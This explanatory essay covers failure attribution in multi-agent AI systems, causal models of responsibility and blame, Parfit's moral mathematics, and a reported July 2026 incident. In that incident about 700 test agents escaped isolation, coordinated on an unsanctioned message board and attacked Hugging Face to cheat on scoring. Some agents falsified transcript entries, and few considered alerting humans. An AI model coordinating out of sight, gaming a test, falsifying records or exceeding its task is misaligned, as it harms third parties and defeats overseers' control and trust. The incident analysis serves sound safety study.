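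This could matter for DoVer's result on mathematics. The system had solved 91 per cent of those problems on its first attempt, so bad luck probably explains some of the failures, and trying again might have fixed them. Luck is a less likely explanation for the AssistantBench results, because the system had solved only 2 of those 28 tasks.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes another approach to the problem. It leaves the instructions unchanged, has the agent decide again at each step, and repeats the rest of the run many times. It then picks the latest step at which deciding again still improves the outcome by a statistically significant amount. In the revenue run this is step 7, which is also the point of no return. Choosing the step with the largest effect would have produced a tie between steps 1, 2 and 3. Shah has tested the rule only on artificial examples with known answers.

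Shah notes that even when a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero, reruns on a commercial service can vary with how the provider groups requests. The rest of the system can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed sequence of actions. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

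The saved states omitted the current position in the computer's random number sequence. Including it removed all the differences. A developer should therefore check that an unedited replay matches the original run, since replays can agree with each other even when the error is present. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, but the effect on a real language model is unknown.

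### Corrections that supply the answer

A correction can also succeed by supplying the answer that the agents were supposed to find. If the developer edits step 1 so that the planner states the correct revenue for 2024, the run will probably succeed, and step 1 will look like the decisive error. The same kind of edit would work in almost any failed run. DCFA is vulnerable to this problem because it writes its corrections with knowledge of the right answer.

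A fair correction uses only information the agent had at that step and changes only the mistake. At step 3, the developer could tell the researcher to check the year at the top of the column, without giving the figure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest repair that works, which limits how much new information a correction can add.

The developer can also insert the correction at a different step. If the correction works equally well there, it is probably supplying the answer. *REFLECT*, a method that revises its diagnosis based on whether a correction rescues the run, included such a test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the test used both corrections at the wrong step and placebo messages.

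### Several errors in one run

The revenue run would not have failed without both errors, as in the AND case. Shah tested a similar example in which each of two steps goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when the agent's decision is redrawn. The probability of failure was 1 with both errors in place and 0.09 with both steps redrawn, leaving a difference of 0.91 to divide between the steps. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each step. These shares do not help to choose which step to repair, since fixing either one would prevent the failure.

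If a run tries several plans and needs only one to succeed, it fails only when every plan fails, so repairing any one plan can rescue it. Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each rescue the same run. Naming a single failure step leaves out the other edits that would have worked.

If two errors are each enough to cause failure, there may be no decisive error. Suppose the analyst also uses the wrong exchange rate every time, and nobody checks it. The run still fails if the developer corrects only the researcher's year or only the analyst's exchange rate. The developer has to correct both steps in the same rerun, as with the two web pages about the heater recall.

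When no single correction can rescue a run, Wang and colleagues fall back on choosing the step whose correction improves the outcome most. In one of their cases, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a piece of code. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and another agent invented a solution from them at step 12. DCFA estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would help but correcting step 12 would help most, so it chose step 12. This fallback can't choose between the researcher and the analyst if the outcome is simply right or wrong, because neither correction alone improves it.

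### Choosing a repair

The developer of the revenue team wants fewer failures in future runs, and the agent that made the original mistake may not be the best one to change. Halving the researcher's error rate would cut failures from 20 to 10 per cent, and so would halving the verifier's. If it is easier to give the verifier a simple program that compares years than to make the researcher more careful, the developer should improve the verifier, even if the researcher was more at fault. A better verifier might also catch other agents' mistakes. But if the researcher's figures also go to people without passing through the verifier, the developer needs to fix the researcher as well. Neither definition of the failure step determines how much responsibility each agent bears, which is a separate question from which agent to change.

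Sometimes the best repair is to a tool. Ma and colleagues found that the browsing agent often failed because it could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files, which better instructions could not solve. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer's edits rescued three cases that had been inconclusive. *Verifying the Verifiers* warns that flaws in the task itself, such as ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments, can also make an agent appear to have failed.

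The developer should test the chosen repair on new runs of many tasks, including tasks the agents already complete. On AssistantBench, DoVer's edits fixed some failed runs, but Ma and colleagues warn that such edits can set a run back.

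## Dividing responsibility among many agents

The revenue team made two errors, and correcting either one would have rescued the run. By contrast, when hundreds of agents take part in something harmful, removing any one of them might not have changed the outcome. In that case, each agent has a removal effect of zero, even though together they caused the harm.

An 11–0 election victory has the same structure, since no single voter could have changed the result. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use this example to turn the idea of an actual cause into a number between 0 and 1.

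### The full test for an actual cause

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would have depended on it in some suitable contingency. To make this exact, they describe a situation with variables and equations. Five variables are enough for Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle: whether each throws (ST and BT), whether each rock hits (SH and BH) and whether the bottle shatters (BS). Suzy's rock arrives first, so

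$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \text{ and not } SH, \qquad BS = SH \text{ or } BH$$

In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. In some contingency, the outcome occurs with the event but not without it. With the event, it must also still occur if any of the variables outside the contingency return to their actual values.
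3. The cause has no superfluous parts. This rules out "Suzy threw and sneezed".

Suzy's throw passes, because if Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy does. Billy's throw fails, even though the bottle would depend on it in the same way if Suzy did not throw. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we restore that fact by setting BH to 0, the bottle does not shatter when Billy throws, which violates the second half of condition 2. The model needs SH and BH to distinguish the two throws in this way.

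### From cause to degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern give an event a degree of responsibility of 0 if it was not a cause. Otherwise its degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of other things that have to change before the outcome depends on this event. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch sides before one more switch changes the winner, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 for everyone in the majority. Each of the six has a degree of 1, and the five losing voters have a degree of 0.

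The table compares these degrees with Shapley shares. The baseline is a vote in which all the winner's supporters vote for the opponent instead.

| Result | Effect of changing one winning vote | Degree of each winning voter | Sum of degrees | Shapley share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 8–3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1/8 |
| 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |

The degrees do not sum to 1, so they cannot be used to divide a total among the agents. In each row, dividing 1 by the degree gives the number of votes that would have had to change to produce a different winner, which is six in the 11–0 vote. The degree therefore extends the marginal question from one agent to the smallest group that could have changed the outcome. Chockler and Halpern also use it to measure how well a system tolerates faults, and they acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have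 been a better name.

A voter who decides a 1–0 election and a voter in the majority of a 100–99 election both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although the second might fairly point out that 99 others voted the same way. Their Shapley shares, 1 and 1/100, reflect this difference, and Halpern was working on a definition that used Shapley shares.

The second doubt is that these measures may not reflect the size of each person's contribution. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. Removing either load would have saved it, so both people have a degree of 1. (The paper gives ½, which does not follow from its definition.) Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each change by its size, but this makes no difference here because each load is already critical without any other change. Shapley's average gives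 each person ½. If we think the first person bears more responsibility, we need a reason from outside both formulas.

### What the agent knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts. The agent may not have known them, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations s that the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable the agent thought each one was:

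$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s) \times (\text{degree of responsibility in } s)$$

Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A voter whose degree of responsibility would be 1 for a 6–5 victory and 1/6 for an 11–0 victory, and who thinks the two are equally likely, has a degree of blame of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/6 = 7/12, whichever happens.

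The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs we use. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the degree of blame is zero relative to the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the side effect and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor should have had. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so neither degree is a full moral judgement.

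### Parfit on shares and sets of acts

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against using the share-of-the-total view as a guide to action. This view credits each member of a group with a share of the benefit that the group produces.

In Parfit's example, floodwater threatens 100 trapped miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save them all. You could be the fourth person, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Your share of the rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, so the share-of-the-total view implies that you should join. But then only 100 people survive, whereas 110 would have survived if you had gone elsewhere.

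The share can also be too small. Suppose there is no fifth person, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Judged by your share of 25, leaving looks better, but if you leave, the hundred miners die. The share was too large in the first case because the other four could save the miners without you, and it is too small here because all four of you are needed.

A defender of the view could subtract from your share any credit you take from someone else. In the first case, joining deprives the fifth person of a share of 25, so your net contribution is 0. This gives the right advice, but only by replacing the share with the marginal effect. A better defence is that shares were never meant to guide this choice. If the miners later offer a reward, it is reasonable to pay each of the four rescuers a quarter of it, and Parfit's examples give no reason to object.

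Parfit also rejected the view that only an act's own effects can make it wrong. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither shot made a difference, so on that view neither was wrong. Parfit argued that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently. This excludes a passer-by, because the victim would have survived if X and Y alone had acted differently.

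This works well for two shooters but less well for large numbers of agents. If an 11–0 vote approved something harmful, any six voters would form a smallest group, giving 462 such groups. Every voter belongs to some of them, but no single group is the one that did the harm. Chockler and Halpern's formula avoids choosing one. In cases like these, an agent's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that includes the agent.

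Someone who wants to judge acts only by their own effects can reply that X could not be sure Y would shoot, or would hit. X's shot therefore added to the risk of death, and X is to blame for taking that risk. Similar reasoning applies to how much X is to blame. The reply is weaker, and Parfit's principle matters most, when each participant is almost certain that the others will act anyway.

### Agents who react to one another

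People voting or shooting simultaneously can't react to each other, whereas AI agents usually act in sequence and see some of what the others have done. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that this causes problems for existing definitions of a cause.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Undoing that act alone would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have tried again. The smallest set of changes that prevents the death covers both occasions. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore "poisoned the water the first time and did not poison it the second time", which oddly includes an occasion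 when the assassin did nothing.

The 2015 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition handles this example better. It lets us hold other actions at their actual values. If we hold fixed that the assassin did nothing at the second chance, the victim would have survived without the first poisoning, so the first poisoning is the cause. But the same rule gives a strange result when a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water and the assassin, who sees this, poisons the wine. If we hold fixed that the wine is poisoned, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death, even though the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water.

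Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a smallest set of changed actions that would have prevented the outcome, given how the agents would have reacted. They count an action in this set as part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the changed version of events, and as part of the contingency otherwise. In the first example, the first poisoning is therefore the cause, and the second occasion is part of the contingency. In the second example, changing the assassin's action alone is enough to save the victim, so the set does not include the bodyguard's choice.

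Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being more persistent. The assassin who would have tried again has a degree of ½, because two actions have to change, while one who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. An agent with ten backup plans, each of which had to be blocked separately, would have a degree of 1/11. Their formula fixes this by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency. It also accounts for how many different causes an agent takes part in, which the original formula does not.

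The choice of definition can greatly change the division of responsibility. The researchers studied a card game played by a team of two agents and looked for the plays that caused the team to fail to win. One five-round draw had 19 combinations of cause and contingency, and most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other as the researchers took more features of those combinations into account. In other games, correcting the causes found by the older definitions changed the two players' degrees of responsibility. The maximum combined change ranged from 0.5 to 1.12, depending on the formula.

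These calculations assume that the investigator knows how each agent would have behaved in other circumstances and every chance event that affected the game. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) relaxes part of this assumption. Its method starts from a record of what happened, infers which chance events could have produced it, and averages the degrees of responsibility over those possibilities. When the record left too many possibilities open, a good estimate could be impossible even with unlimited computing power.

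### Seven hundred attackers

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed these events from the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

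Participation was the easiest thing to establish. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a probable author. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Such figures require nearly complete records, and the first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI supplied covered only about 30 per cent of the attack-related activity.

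The transcripts also show which agents played leading roles. One started the main board. Another, which had the same task, took over its notes and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents found the first way into Hugging Face's systems and directed the attack.

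These findings identify actual causes, but they do not show that removing any of these agents would have prevented the attack. The founder of the main board was probably replaceable, as Suzy was, because several other agents were ready to set one up. Agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge. After OpenAI erased a previous board on 6 July, agents were communicating again within a day of the first new runs. There is no comparable evidence on whether the agent that found the first way in was replaceable.

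Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. This is the closest the incident came to a group removal test, but it does not isolate the effect of the coordinators, because many ordinary participants stopped too and the attack was failing to produce the information the agents wanted.

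If AI agents can be blamed at all, their blame depends partly on what they knew. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Under Parfit's principle, the peers' participation is no excuse, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the others would have gone ahead anyway. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

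### Conditions that the agents shared

Removing one agent would probably have changed little, but changing a condition that affected all of them might have prevented the attack. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI ran the agents in parallel and gave them access to the same software repository, through which they discovered one another. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

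The agents also shared a false belief that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, and since OpenAI ran no such check, they could have submitted those answers and passed.

Wijk and colleagues give a convincing account of how these conditions led to the attack, but it rests on reading what the agents did and wrote. Measuring the effect of each condition would require rerunning the agents with only solvable tasks, with proper isolation, and with both changes together. The investigators could not do this because about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that they were unable to query. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to the model either.

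The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could use. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators used this model to read them. This meant that the model that analysed much of the evidence had also taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not notice it lying deliberately, but could not rule that out. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests.

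The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour originated in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

### The developer's responsibility

OpenAI chose the test and ran the agents without effective isolation. It also switched off the filters that normally restrict GPT-5.6 Sol's use for hacking, because they would have interfered with the test. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but did not investigate this.

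If proper isolation would have prevented the attack, OpenAI's degree of responsibility is 1, however many agents took part. Its share of the total is much harder to determine. Suppose the attack required both the lack of isolation and some minimum number of the 700 agents, and that the agents were interchangeable. Nobody knows the real minimum, so the table shows results for three possible values.

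| Agents needed | OpenAI's degree | Each agent's degree | OpenAI's Shapley share | All the agents' shares together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/700 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1/601 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 700 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's share ranges from almost everything to almost nothing, while its degree of responsibility stays the same. The share also depends on how we list the contributors. If we count the agents as one contributor because nearly all of them ran the same model, OpenAI and the model each get ½. We could also object to counting the agents separately from OpenAI, since OpenAI built and ran them.

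American tort law often avoids this kind of division. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of ½. But under joint and several liability, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the damage, so the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

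Suppose somebody sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This allegation is closer to a claim about the degree of blame than to one about a share of the harm. It concerns what OpenAI knew or should have known before it launched the agents, and the plaintiff could make it without dividing the harm among 700 agents.

Wijk and colleagues report that agents gained administrator access to the shared repository on 26 June and that their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests while it dealt with the vulnerability behind the administrator access, then approved new runs on 7 July. OpenAI therefore knew before the attack that agents had misused this software, but that does not prove it should have foreseen an attack on another company.

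OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If staff knew about those boards at the time, there would be a much stronger case that the company should have expected agents to cooperate again. The evidence of what staff knew is in the company's own records, so auditors cannot determine this from the agents' transcripts.
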